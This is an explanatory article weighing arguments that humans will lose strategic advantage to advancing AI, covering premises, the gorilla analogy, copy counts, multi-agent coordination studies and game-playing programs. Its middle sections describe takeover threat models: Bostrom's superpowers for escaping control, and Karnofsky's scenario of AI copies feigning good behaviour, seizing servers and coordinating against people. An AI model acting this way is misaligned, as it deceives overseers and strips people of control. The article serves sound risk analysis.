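# Loss of human strategic advantage as AI capability advances

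## The argument and its five premises

Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect humans to lose their strategic advantage as AI systems improve. They predict that people will do worse against these systems wherever the result depends on what others do. Games such as chess are the familiar example, but the prediction also covers persuasion, negotiation, hacking, war and long-term planning. Some of these writers expect people to eventually lose control of their own future.

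Three claims are easy to confuse here, but they need different evidence: that AI beats people at a task, that people hold a weaker position overall, and that people lose control of what happens to them. For example, a computer first beat a reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997, but that did not weaken any government.

### Terms

A strategic situation is one in which each party's best action depends on what the other parties do. Suppose two people are haggling over a used car. The seller would take anything above $8,000, the buyer would pay anything up to $10,000, and neither knows the other's limit. The buyer's best opening offer depends on how the seller will read it, and the seller's best reply depends on whether the buyer looks ready to walk away. Digging a ditch is not a strategic situation, because the soil does not respond to the digger's plans.

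Strategic skill is the ability to get good results in such situations by predicting, persuading, planning and adapting. In an election, for example, a campaign manager has to guess which districts the rival will fight for, win over undecided voters, spread a budget over months, and abandon the plan when a scandal breaks.

An election for a single seat is also a zero-sum game, a contest in which one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. The car sale is only partly zero-sum. Any price between the two limits leaves both parties better off, by a total of $2,000, and haggling decides how they split it. A buyer who bargains badly with a sharp dealer and pays $9,900 still gains $100, so one side can do worse than the other and still end up better off than before.

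A party is outmatched in a particular kind of contest when it can expect to do worse than the other side, with the resources each side actually has. An outmatched side can still win now and then by luck. The condition about resources matters more, because it means that the more skilled side can be outmatched. For example, a brilliant general besieging a city with food for three months is outmatched by a dull commander inside with grain for a year.

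Strategic advantage is the position, made up of skill, resources and allies, from which one party can expect to prevail over another. If a friendly army sets out to relieve a besieged town, the town's commander gains strategic advantage without learning anything. Nobody has a good way to measure strategic advantage. A study by RAND, the American research organisation, concluded that even Britain's Ministry of Defence, which plans around the term, needed a firmer theoretical and empirical understanding of it.

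### The premises

Four premises lead to the conclusion that people are increasingly outmatched:

1. Growth: AI's strategic skill keeps rising and passes that of the best human groups.
2. Conversion: greater strategic skill brings better outcomes.
3. Breadth: this holds in the domains where power is won and lost.
4. No offset: people's resources, institutions and own AI tools do not make up the difference.

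The further conclusion, that people lose control of their future, needs one more:

5. Opposed aims or handover: either AI systems have aims that conflict with people's, or people hand decisions over to them until they can no longer take them back.

Premise 1 measures AI against groups because individuals seldom hold much power alone. To meet that standard, an AI would have to surpass armies, companies and governments.

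The return on extra skill can run out, so premise 2 is not the truism it seems to be given the last section's definition of skill. In tic-tac-toe, for example, two competent players draw, and replacing one of them with a genius doesn't change the result. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who writes for the research project AI Impacts, expects that AI can probably go on beating people in zero-sum contests, because winning depends on being better than the opponent. But the prize stays the same size, so the winner gains no more from the contest than people did before.

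The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith provides a usable list of the domains for premise 3. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he calls an AI's capabilities "advanced" if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that grant significant power in today's world: scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and strategy in business, politics or war. He concedes that the list can quickly become outdated, since the tasks that bring power change with technology and society.

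The argument depends heavily on premise 4. Suppose, as a crude model, that strength in a contest is skill multiplied by resources. An AI with twice people's skill and a twentieth of their resources would have a tenth of their strength, and would need twenty times their skill to match them. Real contests are more complicated, but the example shows how premises 1 to 3 could all be true while people kept the upper hand. If AI's skill grows faster than people's advantages in everything else, however, AI will eventually gain the upper hand, unless premise 2 fails first and extra skill stops helping.

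Premises 1 to 4 do not specify whom the AI works for. A client loses nothing by having a lawyer who knows far more law, as long as the lawyer follows the client's instructions, and the same could be true of people and a more capable AI. Premise 5 covers the two ways this arrangement might fail. An AI might be misaligned, meaning that its aims conflict with those of the people it is meant to serve. Or people might lose their influence step by step as institutions depend less on human work and consent, which is known as gradual disempowerment.

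The second route requires more than heavy reliance on machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reserves the phrase "permanent human disempowerment" for a state in which humanity has lost both its influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way of regaining it. Delegation alone falls short of that, since people may keep the right to decide, replacements for the AI, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step towards permanent disempowerment needs its own evidence, and that a high score on a cognitive task provides very little of it.

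Carlsmith considered loss of control much less likely than the capability that would make it possible. He put the chance that the relevant systems would become possible and affordable before 2070 at about 65 percent. His estimate for the whole chain, ending in permanent disempowerment and existential catastrophe, was about 5 percent, which he raised to more than 10 percent in 2022. These are one person's subjective guesses, and he calls them unstable. The gap comes mostly from the later premises, which concern incentives, the difficulty of alignment, and whether people would correct failures in time. Others see a much smaller gap. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) reports that research scientists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned of these dangers for two decades, expect an unprecedented catastrophe if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade.

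### From Good's machine to "strategically superhuman" agents

The reasoning behind premise 1 goes back to the British mathematician Irving John Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion", and it would leave human intelligence far behind.

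The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people need ever make, provided, Good wrote, that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is an early form of premise 5. Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote it with the rest of the passage in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, but some quotations end just before it, including the one in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Good also wrote in the same paper, as Gizmodo notes, that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

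Good wrote about intellect in general and said little about contests. The philosopher Nick Bostrom filled that in with the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, whose sixth chapter names six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, pairs each with its use:

| Superpower | What an AI would use it for |
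|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning support, escaping human control |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover |

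In Bostrom's list, strategizing, manipulation and hacking are strategic skills in the sense defined above, while the other entries mostly produce resources, such as weapons, money and a better mind. The list therefore already mixes the components of strategic advantage. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of global civilisation. Premise 1 requires only that AI surpass the best human groups, which is a much weaker condition, so the argument depends more on premise 4.

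Such powers might produce what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for a single party to achieve complete world domination. How large the lead must be depends on the party's situation. A technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, according to *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on an online forum.

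History offers no clean example. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a discussion that Grace led in the same reading group, one participant proposed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in each of which a few hundred men defeated millions. Others answered that epidemics, hostage-taking and large numbers of local rebels contributed much to the Spanish victories. Another participant pointed out that an AI could recruit local allies too, which weakens this objection.

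The same discussion raised the possibility that the United States could have dominated the world in 1945 if it had been willing to use its monopoly on the atomic bomb without restraint. A sceptic replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and was unlikely to collapse after losing a few cities. Grace argued that even if the country could have done it, no small group inside the country could easily have done the same. This point bears directly on AI, because an advantage belongs to whoever can direct it.

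A team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano observed that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought a decisive lead was plausible mainly if capabilities jumped fast enough to catch everyone else unprepared. Another participant objected that a team need not outproduce the whole world if it can overpower the part that matters, such as a group of armies, or steal what others produce. Christiano replied that theft invites force in return, and that an economically dominant firm would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to succeed in seizing everyone else's.

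Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) does not assume that AI systems are more intelligent than people. It sets aside whether they would want to attack people and considers only whether they could win. By defeat, Karnofsky means that people are killed, enslaved or forcibly contained. He argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could do this if they coordinated, by outnumbering people and gathering more resources. His argument does without most of premise 1 and supports premise 4 directly, because people would have little left to offset any AI advantage if AI systems held the resources.

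The proposal closest to the subject is *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a short essay posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025. It discusses when humanity should count as having "lost the game" to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by taking actions. The essay rejects the usual milestone, artificial general intelligence, as too broad for this purpose, since an AI that cannot solve a Rubik's cube by hand can pay or persuade a person to solve it. It recommends watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action. The relevant skills are those of top chief executives, military officers and statesmen. They include modelling and predicting the world, especially other people; social skills such as persuasion, delegation and building coalitions; and planning and acquiring resources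 over years while adjusting to events.

A reader objected that an unrestricted agent on a laptop, with hardly any money, would not mean that humanity had lost. The author replied that such an agent is not strategically superhuman, because the definition concerns what an agent can do in its situation. The agent would qualify only if it had the resources to rival the most capable human groups. An AI sealed inside a perfect simulation, with no effect on the outside world, has no strategic power, however well it reasons.

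This definition is sensible if the threshold is meant to mark danger. People would lose to an AI through its use of money, access and allies, and a threshold based on reasoning alone would class many harmless systems as dangerous. The definition also takes safeguards into account, since the same software may fall back below the threshold if an agent loses its bank account and network access.

A second reader noticed that this definition raises the threshold for "superhuman" as people grow more capable by using AI, so AI might never reach it however powerful it becomes. The author granted the possibility but did not place much hope in it because of strategy-stealing, the copying of whatever strategy a rival could use. AI systems could also use many of the aids that strengthen people, though not brain implants. The definition is also hard to test. Examining a model on its own could not show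 that it had crossed the threshold, because the threshold depends on the model's circumstances and on what people can muster against it. An agent that did cross it would have satisfied premises 1, 2 and 4 at once, and anyone who doubted that it had would still need to say which of them failed.

### The comparison with gorillas

Many people first meet the argument as a comparison with animals. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that the fate of humankind would depend in the same way on a machine superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell named this the "gorilla problem". In a passage that Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* reproduces, Russell says that the gorilla's ancestors accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to modern humans, and he attributes human control over other species to intelligence.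 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues argue in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that AI systems that no longer needed people would have no more reason to cooperate with them than people have to cooperate with gorillas.

The comparison shows that one species can come to control another's fate without intending to, and that physical strength doesn't prevent this. It is much weaker as proof that more intelligence brings more power. Carlsmith calls it "suggestive, but far from airtight", noting that chimpanzees are far more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Grace makes the same point with elephants and gnats. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (quoted in 8), adds that the much larger growth in brain size before humans appeared brought no comparable gain in power. This is a problem for premise 2, because the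 comparison offers one spectacular case against many in which greater intelligence changed little about which species had power over which.

Differences among people support the same conclusion, though less firmly. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, an advantage far short of domination. But the human range of intelligence is narrow, and modest returns within it are poor evidence about a mind well outside it.

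Brock (2026) objects in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* that the gorilla analogy illustrates helplessness without explaining what the machine can accomplish or how those accomplishments become power over people who may oppose it. That objection is fair, and premises 2, 3 and 4 are meant to supply the explanation. Carlsmith thinks a more important disanalogy is that the apes did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can control many aspects of how they build AI systems and how much power they give them. He treats whether that control will be good enough as a separate question.

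Human dominance may also rest on culture, in the form of accumulated knowledge and cooperation among large numbers of people. If so, a machine somewhat cleverer than one person would not gain that dominance just by being cleverer. Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average American of this century. Alice may struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Most of what Bob enjoys came from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them, stored up and passed on. Carlsmith notes that a single human without upbringing or tools would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Grace also observes that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them.

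Defenders of the comparison reply that something about human minds made a difference long before writing or science. As one member of the 2014 reading group remarked, humans with stone tools spread over the whole planet while chimpanzees stayed where they were. Part of the disagreement is over what "intelligence" means. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) describes the standard view as counting cumulative cultural learning as part of general intelligence. If the term is that broad, intelligence does explain human dominance, but an AI would then need all the abilities the term covers, not just skill at solving problems, to become dominant in the same way.

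Grace's best guess is that AI systems will easily outdo people at drawing on humanity's stock of information and at coordinating with one another, which would put them in a stronger position than a lone genius. But she points out that power in a society comes from a job, an income, legal rights and other people's willingness to listen, and people may choose to grant AI systems few of these.

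## Where an AI's advantage would come from

Besides better coordination, writers expect AI systems to have several other advantages over people: speed, throughput (the amount of text, analysis or action produced in a given time), ease of copying, more practice than any person can get, models of opponents built from large records of behaviour, and freedom from fatigue and fear. Each helps in some contests but not in others.

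### Speed and throughput

Speed is an advantage when the slower side cannot undo what happens before it reacts. DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a simulated dogfighting competition in which an AI pilot beat an experienced human one. The defence analyst Paul Scharre writes in *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (2023) that the AI fired while the two aircraft were racing head-on towards each other. Training rules ban such shots because of the risk of collision, and one fighter pilot thought them "almost impossible" for people.

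Speed gives little advantage when both sides have to wait for something, such as a vote, a harvest or a laboratory result. A negotiator who answers within a second gains little if the other party needs a week to consult its board.

Throughput can come from fast agents or from many agents, and it helps most when one success among many attempts is enough. An attacker who can read every line of a large program needs to find only one usable flaw. But writing two thousand extra pages doesn't help when a judge reads only twenty from each side. Experimenters can measure how much throughput adds to persuasion by limiting an AI to the number of words a person could write.

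### Practice, records and steady nerves

A program that plays against itself can get through more games in a week than a professional plays in a lifetime, so its training covers most kinds of position a human opponent will produce. This works only if the practice resembles the real contest. OpenAI Five, a 2019 system for the team video game Dota 2, won 99.4 percent of more than 7,000 online games. But whenever the game's developer added characters, items or maps, OpenAI's researchers had to perform what they called "surgery" on the model, Scharre reports. When OpenAI let an audience pick a poor set of characters for it, the system kept to its usual tactics and played badly. Today's agents are much more adaptable, but nobody can rehearse a real election or war thousands of times.

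Records of past behaviour let an AI estimate what an opponent will expect. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used a database of 30 million expert moves to estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play one of its own winning moves. Such records lose their value if the opponent changes habits or has none. For example, a model of past hands can't exploit a poker player who bluffs at random in the right proportion. Records matter more where an AI needs people's cooperation. Scharre notes that in Diplomacy, a board game of alliances, agents have to train on human data because those that practise only against themselves play unlike people.

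Fatigue and fear make people lose games that they know how to win. After playing against AlphaStar, a system for the strategy game StarCraft II, the professional Grzegorz Komincz realised how much his play relied on forcing mistakes from opponents. OpenAI Five would attack with a nearly dead character when the risk was worth taking, whereas human players tend to hold back. But an AI gains much less from never sleeping when it faces an organisation, because organisations such as hospitals and navies already deal with fatigue by working in shifts. Fear also keeps people from taking bad risks, so lacking it helps only an agent that judges risks well.

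### Copying, and Karnofsky's count

A human expert takes decades to raise and train, but a developer can copy a trained model onto another machine in minutes, so the number of AI experts depends on the number of chips. Copying gives no edge over a rival who can run as many copies of an equally good model. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers together probably account for less than half of the world's AI computing power, which leaves plenty for others. Copies also share weaknesses, so a trick that beats one is likely to beat the others.

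Karnofsky worked out how large a population of copies might be, on his blog Cold Takes. He took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated AI's computing needs partly by comparison with the human brain. He made four assumptions:

1. Around 2036, a developer builds a system that can do more or less any intellectual task that a person working remotely can do.
2. Training the system takes 10^30 operations (single steps of arithmetic).
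3. Running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second.
4. After training, the developer spends the same amount of computing again on running copies.

Dividing 10^30 by 10^14 gives 10^16 seconds of running time. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so this is roughly 300 million years, or enough to run 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky compares this with the world's working-age population of about 5 billion. The copies would equal 5 to 10 percent of that population and more than a hundred times the personnel of the American armed forces.

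The result depends directly on the second and third assumptions. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. Using her figure with the same training run would give about 32 million copies. He points out that using all of her central assumptions would give more copies than his do, because hers also imply a larger training run.

The calculation gives a different result for a training run of today's size. Developers rarely publish that size, so this estimate uses a round figure of 10^26 operations, a ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, needs 100 to 600 billion operations to produce a token (a word or part of one). At that rate, 10^26 operations would produce between about 170 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens.

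Epoch AI converts tokens into human work by assuming that people think at about 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. With 250 workdays in a year, the training run equals 3 to 17 million years of human work. But a model may need more tokens than a person for the same task. Epoch AI's other method uses software tasks from METR, an organisation that times people on the tasks it gives to AI systems. GPT-5 uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, the run equals 80,000 to 5 million years of human work.

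Even the lowest of these figures is large compared with the number of people who work at the leading AI laboratories, which Epoch AI estimates at roughly 10,000. But the count covers only tasks the model can do, while Karnofsky's copies can do anything a remote worker can.

Estimates based on a single training run also understate what a company could deploy. Final training runs account for a minority of the computing that laboratories buy for research and development, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI estimated that all the chips OpenAI used to run its models in 2025 could support a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a newer estimate, from October 2026, that the memory chips shipped worldwide through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models,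 or billions on efficient open ones. Karnofsky's figure of hundreds of millions no longer looks far-fetched, though no single owner would control all of those AIs.

An owner can also run fewer copies of an AI at higher speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6 percent of its computing power. That is as much thinking as 50 million copies could do at human speed, but the fast copies would be far better at work in which each step depends on the last. They could do 50 years of such reasoning in one year, while most of the slow copies would be idle until earlier steps were finished.

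### The argument from numbers

The count supports Karnofsky's claim that numbers and coordination could be enough without superhuman intelligence. If the copies had the skills of well-paid scientists, engineers and financial traders, they could earn money to rent hardware for more copies and find ways to run each copy on less hardware. Their population could reach billions, with an economy at least as large as the human one. Karnofsky compares this scenario to a vast population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

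Cold Takes argues that switching off the servers might not stop the AI systems, because they would mostly behave well until they had somewhere safe to run. They might recruit people to rent property and servers for them, or take over a company's machines while appearing to do the company's work. A hidden base with enough weapons and allies might then deter an attack, as many small countries do. Karnofsky also thinks that a balance of power among rival companies and governments, all with their own AI, gives people no protection if the AI systems on every side are working together against them.

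The conclusion depends mostly on that "if", and Karnofsky says openly that he is assuming it. If half the copies stayed loyal to people, the same calculation would count in people's favour. He suggests that AI systems could coordinate by emailing each other, but email would not give them a common aim or the ability to work well in a huge team. Premise 5 covers whether they would share an aim. Researchers can already test how well AI systems work in large teams.

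### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026 OpenAI showed what a very large team of AI agents can do. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. This was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents proved that a breakdown can happen, roughly 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then took 17 hours to put the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios's *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

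The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens in less than four days. At Epoch AI's rate of 240,000 tokens per day of human work, this equals about 2,200 years of work.

People still did much of the organising. OpenAI's researchers asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to show that they can break down. After a team of nearly 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, the researchers moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution to build on. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to gather the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others.

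OpenAI described no attempt at the same problem with only a few agents, so its account doesn't show how much the number of agents contributed and how much the model did. The model was new, and OpenAI called it "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, which was itself a strong system.

Mathematics also has no opponent who adapts. The equations stayed the same for all 88 hours, and thousands of failed approaches used up only computing time. In a war or a takeover battle, the other side would change its plans during those hours, and a failed attempt might reveal the attacker's aim. The result is strong evidence that large teams can solve very hard problems, but much weaker evidence of how they would do against an opponent.

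### How well teams of agents coordinate

Adding agents makes some jobs easier and others harder. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, give two simple formulas for this. If each of N agents searches alone and has a probability p of finding the answer, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which rises with N. Now suppose that each agent holds a piece of information and one of them has to collect them all. If each transfer works with probability q, the chance that all of them work is q^(N−1), which falls. With p at 5 percent and q at 95 percent, the results are:

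| Number of agents | At least one finds the answer | One particular agent collects all the information |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19% | 86% |
| 16 | 56% | 46% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.6% |

Any agent might be the one that collects everything, so a team's real chance is higher than the figure in the last column, but at most N times that figure. For large enough teams, it still falls close to zero unless the transfers become more reliable.

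Jha and colleagues tested this with small language models. Each agent held one secret number, and the team had to list all the numbers in order. When the researchers rewarded the whole team for a correct list, teams of four succeeded 93 percent of the time. When they rewarded each agent only for its own answer, teams succeeded 13 percent of the time, because agents learned to wait for the others' numbers and withhold their own. Rewarding the whole team still helped in teams of up to twelve, but every method did poorly with sixteen.

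Larger models have had similar trouble. In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) split data among up to 100 agents and asked every agent for the full answer. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had a success rate of 62 percent on tasks such as finding the largest number. On tasks such as sorting, where any agent's answer may depend on any other's data, its success rate was 12 percent, and no model succeeded with 50 or more agents. The agents often had most of the information they needed but failed to combine it.

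Teams are also weak at tasks that must be done in sequence. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of AI agents with single agents that had the same total computing budget. The best team arrangement performed 81 percent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. On a planning game in which each step constrains the next, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. Teams without a central check also let far more errors through.

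Teams of AI agents fail in some of the same ways as human teams. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reviews an analysis of seven systems on more than 200 tasks. About 42 percent of failures came from poor specification, such as vague roles or no rule for when to stop, and about 37 percent came from breakdowns between agents, such as lost information and conflicting assumptions. Large teams can also waste effort when agents give up nothing by helping each other. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), going from 10 to 20 agents cut GPT-5-mini's efficiency from 95 to 30 percent, although total output generally still rose for competent models.

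Several studies from late 2026 found better results. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), agents shared their findings in a common folder while they worked out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games. Five communicating agents solved as many games as 33 working alone. On one game, all 64 solo attempts failed, while teams of five succeeded 65 percent of the time. The gains required plenty of computing and a clear measure of progress. Where these were lacking, independent agents could do as well or better.

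*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents don't have to read all of each other's messages. They post findings to a shared store and search it, and each search returns only a few results, ranked partly by how often other agents have cited them. When the task was to find contradictions hidden in software manuals, the share found rose from 4 percent with one agent to 29 percent with sixteen and 51 percent with 128, while two rival designs never passed 7 percent. A broken agent did little harm, because no other agent had to wait for it. On a set of theorem-proving problems, though, most of the improvement came from the first sixteen agents.

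So Karnofsky's assumption of good coordination needs support but could hold, and better design has quickly removed some of the obstacles. Results are most encouraging for search, such as looking for flaws in software, and worst for jobs that combine scattered private information with long chains of dependent steps. Running a military campaign involves both. But nearly all of these experiments compare teams of agents with single agents or other teams of agents. Human organisations also lose messages and duplicate work, and premise 1 requires only that AI do better than human organisations.

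### Better ideas or more work

An AI could have an advantage in quality, meaning better ideas, or in quantity, meaning more or faster work. Practice and good models of opponents mostly improve quality, while speed, throughput and copying mostly add quantity. Quantity can sometimes substitute for quality. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model the institute tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. By Epoch AI's conversion, an expert would think through about 600,000 tokens in that time, so a model needed at least fifty times as many.

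More attempts don't help if p in the search formula is zero because the model cannot have the necessary idea. Dividing the work has limits too. In *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), a team of six agents searched only about twice as fast as a single agent on a larger task whose parts affected one another. Epoch AI argues that even millions of automated AI researchers might be held back by the difficulty of dividing their work and recombining it.

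The two kinds of advantage need different defences. An advantage in quantity depends on chips, electricity, money and accounts, and the people who control these can limit them. For example, a website can lock an account after ten wrong passwords, and a government can accept one comment per verified citizen. Karnofsky's scenario is mainly about quantity, so much of it concerns how AI systems might get servers that people cannot switch off.

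Such limits do little against an advantage in quality, since one well-chosen move may be enough. The weaker side then has to get equally good advice or make skill matter less, for example by keeping its plans secret, holding large reserves or refusing to enter the contest.

Limits based on cost also weaken over time. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, an operation that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 next year and $6,000 the year after.

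## Strategy games

Games provide the longest record of machines overtaking people in strategic situations. They are also the clearest evidence for premise 1, because the rules determine who won and machines can be compared with thousands of ranked human players. Machines overtook people first in games where players see everything, and much later in games that hide a great deal from them.

### From open boards to hidden pieces

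IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined enormous numbers of positions and scored them using rules that people had written. Go has too many possible moves for that approach, and no program beat its champions until AlphaGo. The strongest programs since then have learned by self-play, in which a program plays both sides of every game and improves from the results.

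KataGo, a Go program released in 2019, combines self-play with search. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). Before it moves, the program follows the most likely moves and replies several steps ahead, estimates its chances in the positions it reaches, and concentrates on the lines that look best. The move it chooses is usually better than the network's first guess. In training, the network learns to predict the move the search chose and who won, which improves later searches.

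Poker adds hidden cards, which make bluffing possible. A player who bets only on strong hands reveals them by betting, but every extra bluff makes opponents more likely to call the next one. Good players therefore have to mix their actions in the right proportions. Ordinary tree search can't find those proportions, because the value of a bet depends on what the opponent believes about the bettor's cards.

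Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017. It used counterfactual regret minimisation. After a practice hand, the program calculates how much better each rejected action would have done, which is called its regret, and then more often plays the actions with high regret. *Student of Games* (2021) described a single method that played chess, Go, poker and the detective game Scotland Yard strongly.

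In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it meets an enemy piece. Players win by capturing the other side's flag. Wang and colleagues put the game's tree of possible moves at 10^175 times the size of Go's. A player who knows more than the opponent can be ahead even with fewer pieces, according to Physics Today's *AI Researchers Solve Game Theory Behind Stratego*.

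In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the owner of the online Stratego platform Gravon recalled that many players had believed no program would ever compete with them. The paper introduced DeepNash, which reached third place in Gravon's all-time rankings. Google DeepMind (2022) built DeepNash without search during play because the usual search methods didn't work with so many hidden positions.

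In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces could move to. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) report in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* that a program called Obscuro is significantly stronger at the game than the human players they tested, including the world's best.

### How the best Stratego program works

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) returned to using search in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* and reached what they call a "vastly superhuman level". Their program, Ataraxos, uses one neural network to choose moves and another to guess the identity of hidden pieces.

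The first network learned from 163 million games against itself, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026). Moves that led to wins became more likely in later games. A program trained this way can cycle between strategies, learning a new one that beats its last one but loses to an older one. InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026) reports that the researchers allowed large changes to the program's strategy early in training and only small ones later, partly to prevent this.

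During a match, Ataraxos chooses each move in four steps, which one reader's notes on the paper describe:

1. The second network looks at the game so far and draws a sample of possible identities for the opponent's hidden pieces. A piece that has never moved, for example, might be a bomb or the flag, neither of which can move.
2. For each move under consideration, the program plays on for a number of turns from every sampled position, with the first network choosing the moves.
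3. It estimates the chance of winning from each position it reaches, and averages the estimates.
4. It shifts its choice towards the moves with the best averages, but stays close to the strategy it learned in training.

Suppose Ataraxos is considering an attack on an unknown piece. In seven of ten samples the piece is weak, and the attack leaves a 70 percent chance of winning. In the other three it is strong, and the chance is 30 percent. The average is 58 percent, so the attack looks slightly better than a quiet move with a 55 percent chance. The fourth step stops the program from always acting on such small differences, which would make it predictable.

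All this cost "a few thousand dollars," according to Sokota and colleagues, who contrast it with earlier attempts that cost millions and still fell short of the top human players. InternetUA reports that training used 16 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI) for a week, plus four for four days to train the second network. That is 3,072 GPU-hours, or about $6,000 if each costs $2.

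Ataraxos then played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom some consider the best Stratego player ever. It won 15, drew four and lost one. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the developers' archive of the games, reports that the program's strategy stayed fixed throughout the match. Niemeijer knew this and could look for weaknesses from one game to the next, which another former champion considered a large handicap for the program. At the 2025 world championship, the program won 38 of 40 games against players who challenged it.

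### Real time

Unlike the turn-based games above, Generals.io is an online war game in which both sides move at once, every half second. Each player commands an army on a grid, takes territory that produces more troops, and wins by capturing the enemy's base. Players see only the cells next to their own, plus a scoreboard with everyone's total land and troops. They can hide an attack behind a feint, and must choose between troops now and investments that bring gains later.

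Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained an agent for two-player Generals.io in seven days on four GPUs (*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). It used no human games, and its only reward signal was whether it won or lost. Since a player that moves at random almost never finds a distant enemy base, training began with the two bases a few cells apart and moved them further away as the agent improved. The agent played only against its current self, whereas earlier systems for complex real-time games, such as OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, trained against collections of past or specialised opponents.

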